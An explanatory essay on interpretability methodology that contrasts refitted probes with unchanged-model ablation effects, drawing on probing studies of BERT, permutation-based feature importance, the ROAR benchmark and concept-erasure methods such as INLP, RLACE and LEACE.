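# Does ablation with a refitted probe show what a model uses, or only what can still be decoded?

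## Background: finding a property in a network and showing that the network uses it

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A standard method is to search the network's internal states for a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. Researchers have found many properties this way, but finding a property does not show that the network uses it. To investigate whether it does, researchers commonly delete the property from the internal state and look at what changes.

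In the sentence "The boy with the keys ___ the door", English speakers fill the gap with "opens" because the subject is "boy", even though the plural noun "keys" is closer. Google trained BERT, a language model it released in 2018, to guess hidden words like this one from the words around them. BERT gets the sentence right if it gives "opens" a higher probability than "open", which requires the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural).

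BERT first turns each word, and the placeholder that marks the gap, into a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then recompute the list at every position in turn, using the lists at the other positions. The list at one position after one layer is called an activation. The activation at the gap after the last layer determines the probabilities for the missing word. The placeholder is the same in every sentence, so its initial list contains no information about grammatical number. That information has to come from the other words, chiefly "boy". In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) could read no information about number at the gap before the first layer, then steadily more, until almost no uncertainty remained by the middle layers.

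Their instrument was a linear probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property, leaving the network's own weights alone. The linear kind computes

p(singular | h) = σ(θ·h + b)

Here h is the activation, θ is a list of 768 learned weights and b is a learned constant. The product θ·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. θ is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and the probe measures how far h extends along that direction. If the probe predicts well on sentences outside its training set, number is decodable from h.

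Ablation deletes part of an activation during a run of the network. In the simplest case the researcher removes whatever lies along θ,

h′ = h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ

and hands h′ to the next layer in place of h. Multiplying out shows that θ·h′ is zero for every sentence, so the old probe now gives the same answer, σ(b), for "boy" and for "boys".

### Extractable is necessary, not sufficient

A network cannot use information that its activations lack. The formal version of this is the data processing inequality. Write Z for the number of the subject and I(Z;h) for the mutual information between Z and h, meaning the average amount by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z (for a two-way property like number, one bit at most). If the output Y depends on the sentence only through h, then

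I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;h)

Later layers can lose information about Z but cannot create any. If singular and plural subjects produced the same distribution of activations at layer 5, across all positions, they would also produce the same distribution of outputs, and the fact that "boy" is singular could not raise the probability BERT gives to "opens". If number is missing from a single position, later layers cannot get it from that position but may still get it from another.

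Lasri and colleagues conclude that a property must at least be extractable for the model to use it. "Extractable" here has to mean extractable by some function, not necessarily a linear one. Suppose an activation had only two values, and the subject were singular exactly when both had the same sign. No straight line separates the singular cases from the plural ones, so a linear probe would do poorly, but a later nonlinear layer could recover grammatical number perfectly. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence that a property is absent, but it doesn't prove it.

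The converse fails for a simpler reason. The inequality limits how much information about number later layers can have, but it doesn't guarantee that they use any of it. They may give the direction θ no weight. Lasri and colleagues also provide a real example from BERT. A linear probe can decode the number of the subject noun almost perfectly from the noun's own activation at every layer. They then used amnesic probing to delete number from that activation, removing one direction after another until no linear probe could find it, and measured how often BERT still chose the right verb form. Deleting 51 directions at layer 1 lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting 39 at layer 9 didn't lower it. Removing equally many random directions did no harm at either layer. By layer 9 the information has evidently moved elsewhere, and what remains at "boy" is decodable but doesn't affect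 the choice of verb.

Lasri and colleagues define an encoding as the subspace from which a property is extracted. A functional encoding is one that the model uses to make its predictions. A spurious encoding lets a probe extract the property, but the model may not use it. The two layers above suggest that one network can hold both kinds for the same property, so the question "does BERT use number?" has a clear answer only when it specifies where in the network and for which task.

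### Meaningless labels and unneeded properties

The first doubt about probes was that a high score might reflect the probe's own learning more than anything in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they built a control task that used the same words and tags but assigned each vocabulary item a tag at random. If "keys" was assigned the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence. Knowledge of language doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can only identify the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

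| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, shrunk | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, shrunk | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score nearly the same on real tags but very differently on random tags, which the large nonlinear probe learned almost as well as the real ones. When the task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the same type of probe did slightly better on randomly assigned parents than on real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy could also change which layer looked better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scored a little below the first on real tags (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the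 first layer rely more on word identity.

A selective probe addresses the first worry but not a second, which is that activations can contain information the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) investigated this by training networks on data in which a property was useless for the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a dataset of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the network choose an answer. They made a similar set with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data.

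Probes then performed almost equally well on the two groups. For one recurrent network, a probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on past tense alone and 82.9% after ordinary training; guessing gives 50%. For subject number, the figures were 78.8% and 79.5%. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a separate comparison on the full dataset, replacing those vectors with random ones cut tense accuracy for this network from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random starting vectors, networks for which tense was useless encoded it about as well as those for which it might have been useful.

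This design does not rule out that the networks use tense. Training a network only on past-tense sentences does not reward using tense, but it does not teach the network to ignore tense either, and Ravichander and colleagues did not delete tense from the trained networks to see whether their answers changed. Their synthetic experiment comes closer to ruling out such use. The task was to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and in one version the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. The network was trained on strings with and without "c", and distinguishing them did not help with the task. A probe could still detect "c" well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less while doing the main task about as well, which suggests that spare capacity plays some role.

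Practice has changed since, partly because researchers disagreed about what a good control is. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to random tags because the control task always gives a word the same label, whereas a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, they argued, and the task no longer resembles language. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, a measure that penalises the probe's complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed reporting accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can game either alone.

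Researchers still use controls like Hewitt and Liang's, now adapted to the shortcut that a particular probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from the written reasoning of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict which activations will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could use position in the reasoning to predict success. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

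Correlated properties are harder to control for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting word identity and inferring the category from it. They instead predict the activation from a list of known properties and measure how much worse the prediction becomes without each one. They state that this method is also observational and does not show what the model computes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, dates the peak of plain probing to 2016–2019 and still warns about what can be concluded from the presence of information alone.

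### The same inference in brains

Neuroscientists had faced this problem earlier. They train classifiers on brain recordings, often from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), to tell which stimulus a person was looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) called the usual inference the "decoder's dictum". It holds that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, that is strong evidence that the pattern represents the information. The argument for it is that a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs and downstream neurons plausibly do something similar, so whatever the classifier can find should also be available to the brain.

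Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference between conditions, including accidents of how the recording samples the tissue. In their best example, visual motion, most cells in the area called V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion at all. Yet one fMRI study they cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, so ranking the two areas by decodability would wrongly put V1 first. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. In macaques, fMRI classifiers could not recover the identity of a face from regions where single-neuron recordings show that identity is strongly represented.

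They also don't accept a correlation between decoding and behaviour as sufficient, since a region can carry information that only accompanies the information the brain acts on. They ask for a psychologically plausible model that predicts behaviour, such as reaction times, from the structure of the activity. This is a sensible demand where researchers can do little more than record, but someone studying BERT can edit an activation and run the rest of the network again.

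### Harding's criteria

That possibility is central to *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), which turns conditions on representation that many philosophers of cognitive science accept into tests on a network. The first condition, Information, requires the property to be decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it well on new inputs. Harding's other two conditions are Use and Misrepresentation.

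To use a property, a network must draw on that information to perform its task. The test is an ablation that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain and leaves the predictions of probes for all other properties roughly as they were. A probe is plausible if it could stand in for the way later layers read the activation. If the network's output gets worse "in an expected way" after this ablation, the network was using the information. For example, suppose BERT gives "opens" 99% and "open" 1%, comparing just those two. An ablation that removes number should bring them to about 50% each. If BERT switches to "opened" instead, it may well score worse, but that would be little evidence that it was using number.

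Misrepresentation requires that the activation can represent the property incorrectly. If BERT predicts "open" after "The boy with the keys" because some activation marks the subject as plural, then editing only that activation's number towards singular should change the prediction to "opens". Setting a property to a chosen value, instead of deleting it, is also the basic operation in causal abstraction. Harding presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and the tests as ideals that real experiments approximate to some degree. Nobody can train every plausible probe or list every other property that an edit might disturb.

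Harding's test of Use relies on probes to check what the edit removed, and on the network's later layers to check whether the removal mattered. Many experiments make only one of these checks. After a researcher removes the direction θ from the activation at "boy", the old probe fails by construction. The researcher can then train a new probe on the edited activations to look for number in the remaining directions, or pass the edited activation through BERT's remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, and see whether "opens" still beats "open". These two checks can disagree, because the new probe may find number even when BERT fails, or miss it even when BERT's behavior is unchanged.

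## What a refitted readout measures and what the unchanged model measures

To say exactly what a refitted probe and the unchanged later layers each measure, call the original activation h, the edit E and the edited activation E(h). Every input has a value of the property, z, and a correct answer to the model's task, y. In the running example z is the subject's number and y is the right verb form. The later layers, f, compute an answer from an activation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, divide a model in much the same way, into an encoder that produces h and a classifier that predicts y from it. Three quantities then describe the edit:

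D(E) = the best accuracy on z of any probe trained on E(h)

Δ(E) = accuracy of f(h) on y − accuracy of f(E(h)) on y

R(E) = the best accuracy on y of any task head trained on E(h)

A task head is the part of a network that turns activations into answers. For R, the researcher trains a new head. "Any" means any member of a family the researcher chooses beforehand, such as all linear classifiers.

Only Δ depends on f, because Δ describes how one particular set of weights responds to E(h). D and R describe what is left in E(h), so they would stay the same if someone replaced the weights in BERT's later layers with random numbers.

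D and R are also harder to measure precisely than Δ. A trained probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on D, since another probe might do better. Measuring Δ requires only two runs of f on the same inputs, with no training.

### One bit, stored twice

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which z is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the activation contains it twice, so h = (z, z). The task is to report z. A researcher has trained a probe that happens to use only the first coordinate, and deletes that coordinate, which leaves E(h) = (0, z). The table gives the accuracy of two probes and five possible models, each of which answers 1 when its condition holds. The last model's activation has a third coordinate, w, which is an independent coin flip, and its task is to report w instead of z.

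| Accuracy (%) | Unedited | First coordinate deleted | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe for z: h₁ > 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Refitted probe for z | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Model that reads the first: h₁ > 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Model that reads the second: h₂ > 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Model that adds them: h₁ + h₂ > 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Model that adds them: h₁ + h₂ > 1.2 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
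| Model that ignores z: w > 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the first deletion, the refitted probe scores 100% for every model, while Δ is 50 points for some models and zero for others. The model that reads the second coordinate and the model that ignores z give identical results at this stage, and only deleting both copies distinguishes them.

The two models that add the coordinates use both copies with equal weight, but the deletion leaves one unharmed and reduces the other to guessing. On unedited activations the sum is 0 or 2, so both thresholds give perfect accuracy. After the deletion the sum is 0 or 1, and the model with the higher threshold always answers 0. The result also depends on the replacement value. If the researcher had set the first coordinate to its average, 0.5, the sums would have been 0.5 and 1.5, and both models would have kept their 100% accuracy.

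The example also depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe with equal weights on both has the direction θ = (1, 1), and removing that direction turns the activation (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases both copies. With real activations, removing a single direction is often not enough to erase a property. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), removing one direction left a one-bit property fully decodable. Removing two, four or eight directions lowered decodability to about 0.6 at layer 32 but left it at 0.91 or higher at layer 24.

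An edit can even harm a model without deleting anything. Suppose the researcher multiplies the first coordinate by 0.01. The model that reads it now receives 0 or 0.01, never reaches its threshold of 0.5, and falls to 50%. A refitted probe only has to make its weight a hundred times larger. In general, if the edit multiplies activations by an invertible matrix A, a linear probe with weights θ has an exact substitute with weights θ′:

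h′ = Ah,  θ′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀθ,  so θ′·h′ = θ·h

D therefore cannot change for linear probes, apart from numerical and small-sample effects. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) reports an example from language models, an edit that shrinks some directions without removing them. Across three models and seven properties, new probes had an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the edit. Removing a single direction with LEACE, an erasure method, lowered the average to 0.663, while removing a random direction left it at 0.893. The experiments did not include generating text after the erasure, so these figures measure D but do not measure Δ.

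### What each pair of results permits

| Refitted probe | Unchanged model | What one may conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Harmed | f depends on something the edit changed, although z is still decodable | Whether that something was z, and whether f could work without z |
| Recovers | Unharmed | f does not need the part that the edit deleted | Whether f uses z, since it may use another copy |
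| Fails | Harmed | Evidence that f uses z here, if deleting random directions does much less harm | Whether the edit also removed other information that f needs |
| Fails | Unharmed | f does not need z from this place in any form that this family of probes can find | Whether f uses a form they cannot find, or gets z from elsewhere |

A model can use a property and still belong in the second row. The model that reads the second coordinate uses only z, yet its behaviour does not change when the probe's direction is deleted. Researchers misread this row most often, concluding from the unchanged behaviour that the model does not use the property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* treats unchanged behaviour as evidence about use only "if the ablation worked". The property survived the paper's ablation, so the paper drew no causal conclusion from the model's unchanged behaviour.

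In the first row, if random deletions of the same size do no damage, then f depends on the deleted direction. This does not show that the model needs z. The direction may also have contained something else, which the refitted probe cannot detect because it predicts only z.

Lasri and colleagues erased number from BERT's representation of the subject noun, once at layer 1 and once at layer 9. The layer 1 erasure belongs in the third row of the table and the layer 9 erasure in the fourth. The layer 9 result is compatible with BERT using number at the gap.

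"Recovers" and "harmed" are matters of degree. A refitted probe may drop from 95% to 70% when guessing gives 50%, and a model may lose four points. Such results fall between the rows, and assigning them to the nearest row discards information. Reporting D and Δ as numbers, each next to its value for random deletions, is safer.

### Where the refitting happens

A researcher can also train the new probe on a layer after the edited one, once f has begun to process E(h), and may get a different result. In the model that reads the first coordinate, suppose the next layer passes on a single number, 1 if h₁ > 0.5 and 0 otherwise. After the deletion that number is always 0, so a probe refitted there scores 50%, although one refitted at the edited layer scores 100%.

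So a probe at a later layer is sensitive to f in a way that D is not. It still does not measure whether the model relies on z, because f may carry z through every layer without using it to compute the answer. A later probe may also decode z even when a probe at the edited layer cannot, because the layers in between may turn a nonlinear encoding of z into a linear one or copy z in from another position.

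*From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026) uses this design on a model that processes images and text. It silences one type of component in three consecutive layers, then measures how well a probe at layer 35 can estimate depth (distance from the camera). The main analysis leaves out runs that silence both types of component together, because the three layers would then pass their input on unchanged and the probe would in effect read an earlier layer.

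Retraining the task head gives R. When the task is to report z, R and D are the same number. They differ when the answer depends on something else. For example, a new head for w scores 100% even after both copies of z are gone. Elazar and colleagues use a retrained head as a control. After erasing a property from BERT's activations, they supply its correct value as an extra input and fine-tune the word-prediction layer. If accuracy returns, they take this as evidence that losing the property was enough to explain the earlier drop. This is a reasonable check on the edit, but the recovery depends on newly trained weights. Only the earlier drop, measured in the unchanged BERT, bears on what BERT had relied on.

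R is also an upper bound on the unchanged model's accuracy after the edit if f belongs to the family of heads from which the researcher is choosing, because f cannot do better on E(h) than the best head in that family. In that case, an edit that pushes R below the model's original accuracy must harm the model. But an edit can also harm the model without pushing R that low, as the model that reads the first coordinate shows. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests refitted readouts and the unchanged model separately. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features and then reconstructs it imperfectly. The paper's version aims to preserve what refitted readouts can extract. To test whether an unchanged network could also use the reconstructions, they were inserted into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 2,048 new text sequences. They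 disturbed its predictions 1–3% less than ordinary reconstructions did. The paper cautions that this result on ordinary text does not imply that GPT-2 keeps its performance on every task.

The choice between a frozen and a refitted probe matters in the same way when training changes the activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding problems. The score of a probe fitted to the original model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the apparent loss. The paper notes that the comparison does not distinguish a rotation of the encoding from a loss of information.

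A frozen readout has a fixed threshold as well as fixed weights, but some measures of success don't depend on the threshold. AUROC, for example, is only the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), AUROC stayed above 0.90 under every transformation the paper applied, yet 4.2–9.5% of the frozen readout's decisions changed. The model with the threshold of 1.2 fails because none of its sums reaches the threshold, even though they still rank every case correctly.

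### Permuting a variable or retraining without it

Statisticians face the same choice when they want to know how important an input variable is to a prediction. They can scramble the variable and rerun the model they already have, or remove it and fit a new one. Breiman introduced the first method in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into a definition. The model reliance of a fixed model f on a variable X₁ is

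MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f)

Here e_orig is the model's expected loss on ordinary cases, and e_switch is its expected loss when each case's X₁ is replaced with that of another case, drawn at random, while its other variables stay the same. The replacement makes X₁ useless for predicting the answer but preserves its overall distribution. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on X₁, and a ratio of 2 means the replacement doubles the loss. The other procedure, which Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, fits a new model without X₁ and compares the two models' losses. They point out that the result is a function of both models, so it does not measure how much either one relies on X₁.

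The difference is starkest when two predictors are duplicates. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are both exact copies of a variable X with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is Y = X + ε, where the noise ε has variance 0.5. A linear model predicts β₁X₁ + β₂X₂. Whenever β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, the prediction is simply X and the expected squared error is 0.5, so no amount of ordinary data can tell these models apart. Now switch X₁. The term β₁X becomes β₁X′, where X′ comes from another case, and the error becomes β₁(X − X′) + ε. Its mean square is 2β₁² + 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives

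MR(f) = 1 + 4β₁²

The table lists this next to the results of other procedures, all as multiples of the original loss.

| Weights (β₁, β₂) | Switch X₁ | Switch both together | Retrain without X₁ | Retrain without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| (½, ½) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The retraining columns are constant because they don't depend on the old weights. Retraining without X₁ does not hurt performance even for the model that used only X₁, just as the refitted probe recovers z from (0, z). Removing both copies shows that X matters, but the fixed model does worse than the retrained one (5 against 3) because it still gives full weight to a variable that is now noise, while the retrained model learns not to use it. Some of the harm to an unchanged model can therefore come from relying on misleading values, as well as from lost information. Fisher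 and colleagues propose reporting the range of reliance across models that predict about equally well. With non-negative weights, the range for X₁ here is 1 to 5.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against ever scrambling a variable in a fixed model. When variables depend on each other, scrambling one of them produces cases unlike any in the training data. For example, if a dataset records both sex and pregnancy status, scrambling pregnancy status means the model must make predictions for pregnant men. The variable's importance score then depends on how the model extrapolates to such cases. Hooker and Mentch tested this with ten simulated variables, giving x₁ to x₅ equal true effects. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and small neural networks ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above a variable with a 20% larger effect. Linear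 models, which extrapolate correctly when the true relationship is linear, ranked the variables correctly.

Retraining errs in the other direction. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected score of variable j after scrambling it in the fixed model is

2β_j² Σ(x_j − x̄_j)²

whereas the score after scrambling it and fitting a new model is, approximately,

2β_j² Σδ_j²

In the second formula, δ_j is the part of x_j that can't be predicted from the other variables. If x₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂ and none with the rest, δ₁ has 19% of the variance of x₁, so the retraining score is about a fifth of the score from the first formula. If x₁ is an exact duplicate of another variable, its retraining score is zero. To address this, Hooker and Mentch propose removing or scrambling pairs of variables together before fitting the new model. In a model of real data on hourly bicycle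 rentals, temperature looked important under the usual permutation score but quite unimportant after retraining.

A middle course, which Fisher and colleagues call conditional model reliance, is to scramble X₁ only among cases that have the same X₂. This keeps the model fixed and avoids impossible combinations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, offer a practical version for continuous variables. They convert each variable to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors among cases, and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the variables is a Gaussian copula.

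When predictors are duplicates, though, this remedy can't show which one a model uses. Cases with the same X₂ have the same X₁, so shuffling X₁ among them changes nothing, and conditional reliance is 1 for every row of the table above. The three models behave differently only when X₁ and X₂ differ, which never happens in the data. Finding out which copy a model uses therefore requires giving it an input that does not occur naturally. Hooker and Mentch's objection is decisive if the aim is to learn what matters for Y, but if the aim is to learn what a fixed model does with X₁, it is a serious warning about noise. In their simulations, neural networks trained on different samples from the same distribution varied much more outside the data than inside it.

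### Remove and retrain: the ROAR benchmark

Retraining has been used to judge attribution methods, which score each pixel of an image by its importance to a network's answer. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that when deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the cause may be either the loss of important pixels or the altered images' being unlike those the network was trained on. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trains five new networks from scratch for each condition. The better the attribution method, the more the accuracy of the retrained networks should fall.

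Deleting pixels at random showed how much retraining matters. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. After 90% of the pixels were deleted at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the original network's inability to handle such images, and most of the information needed to classify them was still there. Under ROAR, three widely used attribution methods (gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients) did worse than random deletion, although they had seemed to work without retraining. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random deletion.

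Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one whose attributions they are testing. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. This is plausible for photographs, but it is an inference from one network to another. The inference fails when inputs are duplicated, as they also recognise. If a network uses X₁ and ignores its copy, an attribution method that correctly ranks X₁ first gets no credit when ROAR deletes X₁, because the retrained network can use the copy instead. They therefore delete increasing fractions of the input, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once the last copy is gone. This can reveal redundancy, but it cannot show which copy the original network used.

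Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a method can also improve its ROAR score by discarding information about the network. In their smallest example, the input is two independent random bits and the label equals the first. When an attribution method correctly reports that a model treats the second bit as important, ROAR deletes that bit, and a retrained model still reads the label from the first. A fixed rule that always ranks the first bit higher contains no information about any model, but it gets a perfect score because ROAR always deletes the bit that equals the label.

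Song and colleagues found a similar effect with photographs. They blurred attribution maps with two standard filters that have no access to the network or the image. By the data processing inequality, blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with the other. Blurring probably improves the score because it groups the deleted pixels into compact regions. Neighbouring pixels are partly redundant, so much of the picture can be recovered when the deletions are scattered, but not when they form a solid block. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 61.95% accuracy when 90% of pixels were deleted at random, but only 5.33% when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted.

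Retrained networks can also learn from the shape of the deleted region, a leak that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022. They designed a variant called ROAD to reduce this leak, but blurring the attribution maps improved ROAD scores just as reliably, in 76 and 78 of 81 comparisons. Song and colleagues still consider both benchmarks useful if researchers report each map's blurriness along with its score.

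## Erasing a property until a refitted probe fails

An edit can defeat a refitted probe only if it gives the same edited activation to inputs that used to have different ones. As long as the original can still be computed from the edited version, any probe that worked before the edit has a counterpart that works after it. For multiplication by an invertible matrix A, the counterpart of a linear probe θ is θ′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀθ. The same weights work if the edit keeps a centre m fixed,

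h′ = m + A(h − m)

and only the probe's constant has to change, from b to b′ = b + θ·m − θ′·m. Then θ·h + b equals θ′·h′ + b′ for every input.

Razdan and Balamurugan's soft filter in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* is an edit of this kind. It shrinks activations most along the directions in which they vary most, multiplying them by 1/(1 + α²λ) along a direction with variance λ, where α is a setting of the filter. That factor is never zero, so the filter can be inverted. This is why new probes for whether a prompt asked the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy or humour, or its opposite averaged .893 with and without the filter. The filter was also mild, since even the most strongly filtered direction kept 83% of its length.

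Stronger invertible edits can make a refitted probe fail in practice even though the information is still there, because the new probe may need very large weights or more data than the researcher has. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained new probes to detect toxicity in a language model's activations. Accuracy was 86.8% on untouched activations and 71.3% after an invertible edit called MiMiC, but it rose back to 84.9% when they inverted the edit before probing. Most of the drop therefore came from the edit making toxicity harder for the probe to detect, rather than removing the information.

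### Deleting one probe direction after another

Real erasure has to delete at least one direction completely. The obvious candidate is the one the probe uses, and iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, starts there:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations and call its weights θ.
2. Remove that direction from every activation.
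3. Train a new probe from scratch on the result, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class, or for a fixed number of rounds.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions when the property has two values. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, using the words most strongly associated with men or with women. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds.

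INLP often needs many rounds. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) applied it to BERT's representations of short biographies. Before erasure, a linear probe could predict the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. One round lowered the accuracy only to 99.0%. After 100 rounds it was 53.2%, about the same as always guessing the majority gender, but a newly trained classifier's accuracy on the person's profession had also dropped, from 79.1% to 71.9%.

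Their explanation is that the direction that predicts a property best is generally not the one whose removal hurts prediction most. If c is the covariance between the activation and the property, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation, then the best least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹c, but deleting the direction c is enough to make every such probe useless. The two directions usually differ when the activation's coordinates are correlated. INLP then deletes Σ⁻¹c instead of c, so it has to keep deleting directions.

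RLACE, the method in the same paper, searches for the right direction through a game between a probe θ and a projection P that may delete only k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ loss(zₙ, θ·Phₙ)

The algorithm alternates between a small change to θ that lowers the probe's loss and a small change to P that raises it. Such games are hard to solve over projections, which do not form a convex set. RLACE therefore lets P range over a larger convex set (symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace) and moves P back into that set after each step. Deleting a single direction this way reduced gender accuracy to 52.5% and left profession accuracy at 78.9%.

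The paper also shows why the final test needs a probe trained from scratch. For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself against an adversary trained to predict gender. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but new adversaries recovered gender with over 99% accuracy, so the fine-tuning had hidden gender only from the original adversary.

### Equal class means

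For two-way properties, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which needs no probe. It takes the difference δ between the two classes' average activations and deletes that one direction. On the word vectors, this protected against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

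Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. "Better" means a lower expected loss, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as cross-entropy. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. For a linear probe, that average is the score at the class mean. If all classes share a mean, they also share an average score, and guessing that score every time does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a probe can get a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess by giving a little weight to the difference.

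Many edits make the means equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations. It subtracts the overall mean μ and rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, a step called whitening. It then finds the part that covaries with the property, undoes the whitening and subtracts that part from the original:

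LEACE(h) = h − W⁺QW(h − μ)

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ its (pseudo)inverse, and Q the projection onto the directions that covary with the property after whitening. With two classes this simplifies to

LEACE(h) = h − [q·(h − μ) / q·δ] δ,  with q = Σ⁺δ

where Σ⁺ is the (pseudo)inverse of Σ. The vector q points the same way as the least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe's direction to measure how much to subtract, but it subtracts along the difference in means. INLP uses the probe's direction for both jobs, and mean projection uses δ for both. Only subtraction along δ can equalise the means in one step, which is why a single round of INLP usually fails. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, q and δ are parallel and LEACE matches mean projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a corresponding result for steering, where researchers delete a concept's direction to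 change what a model generates.

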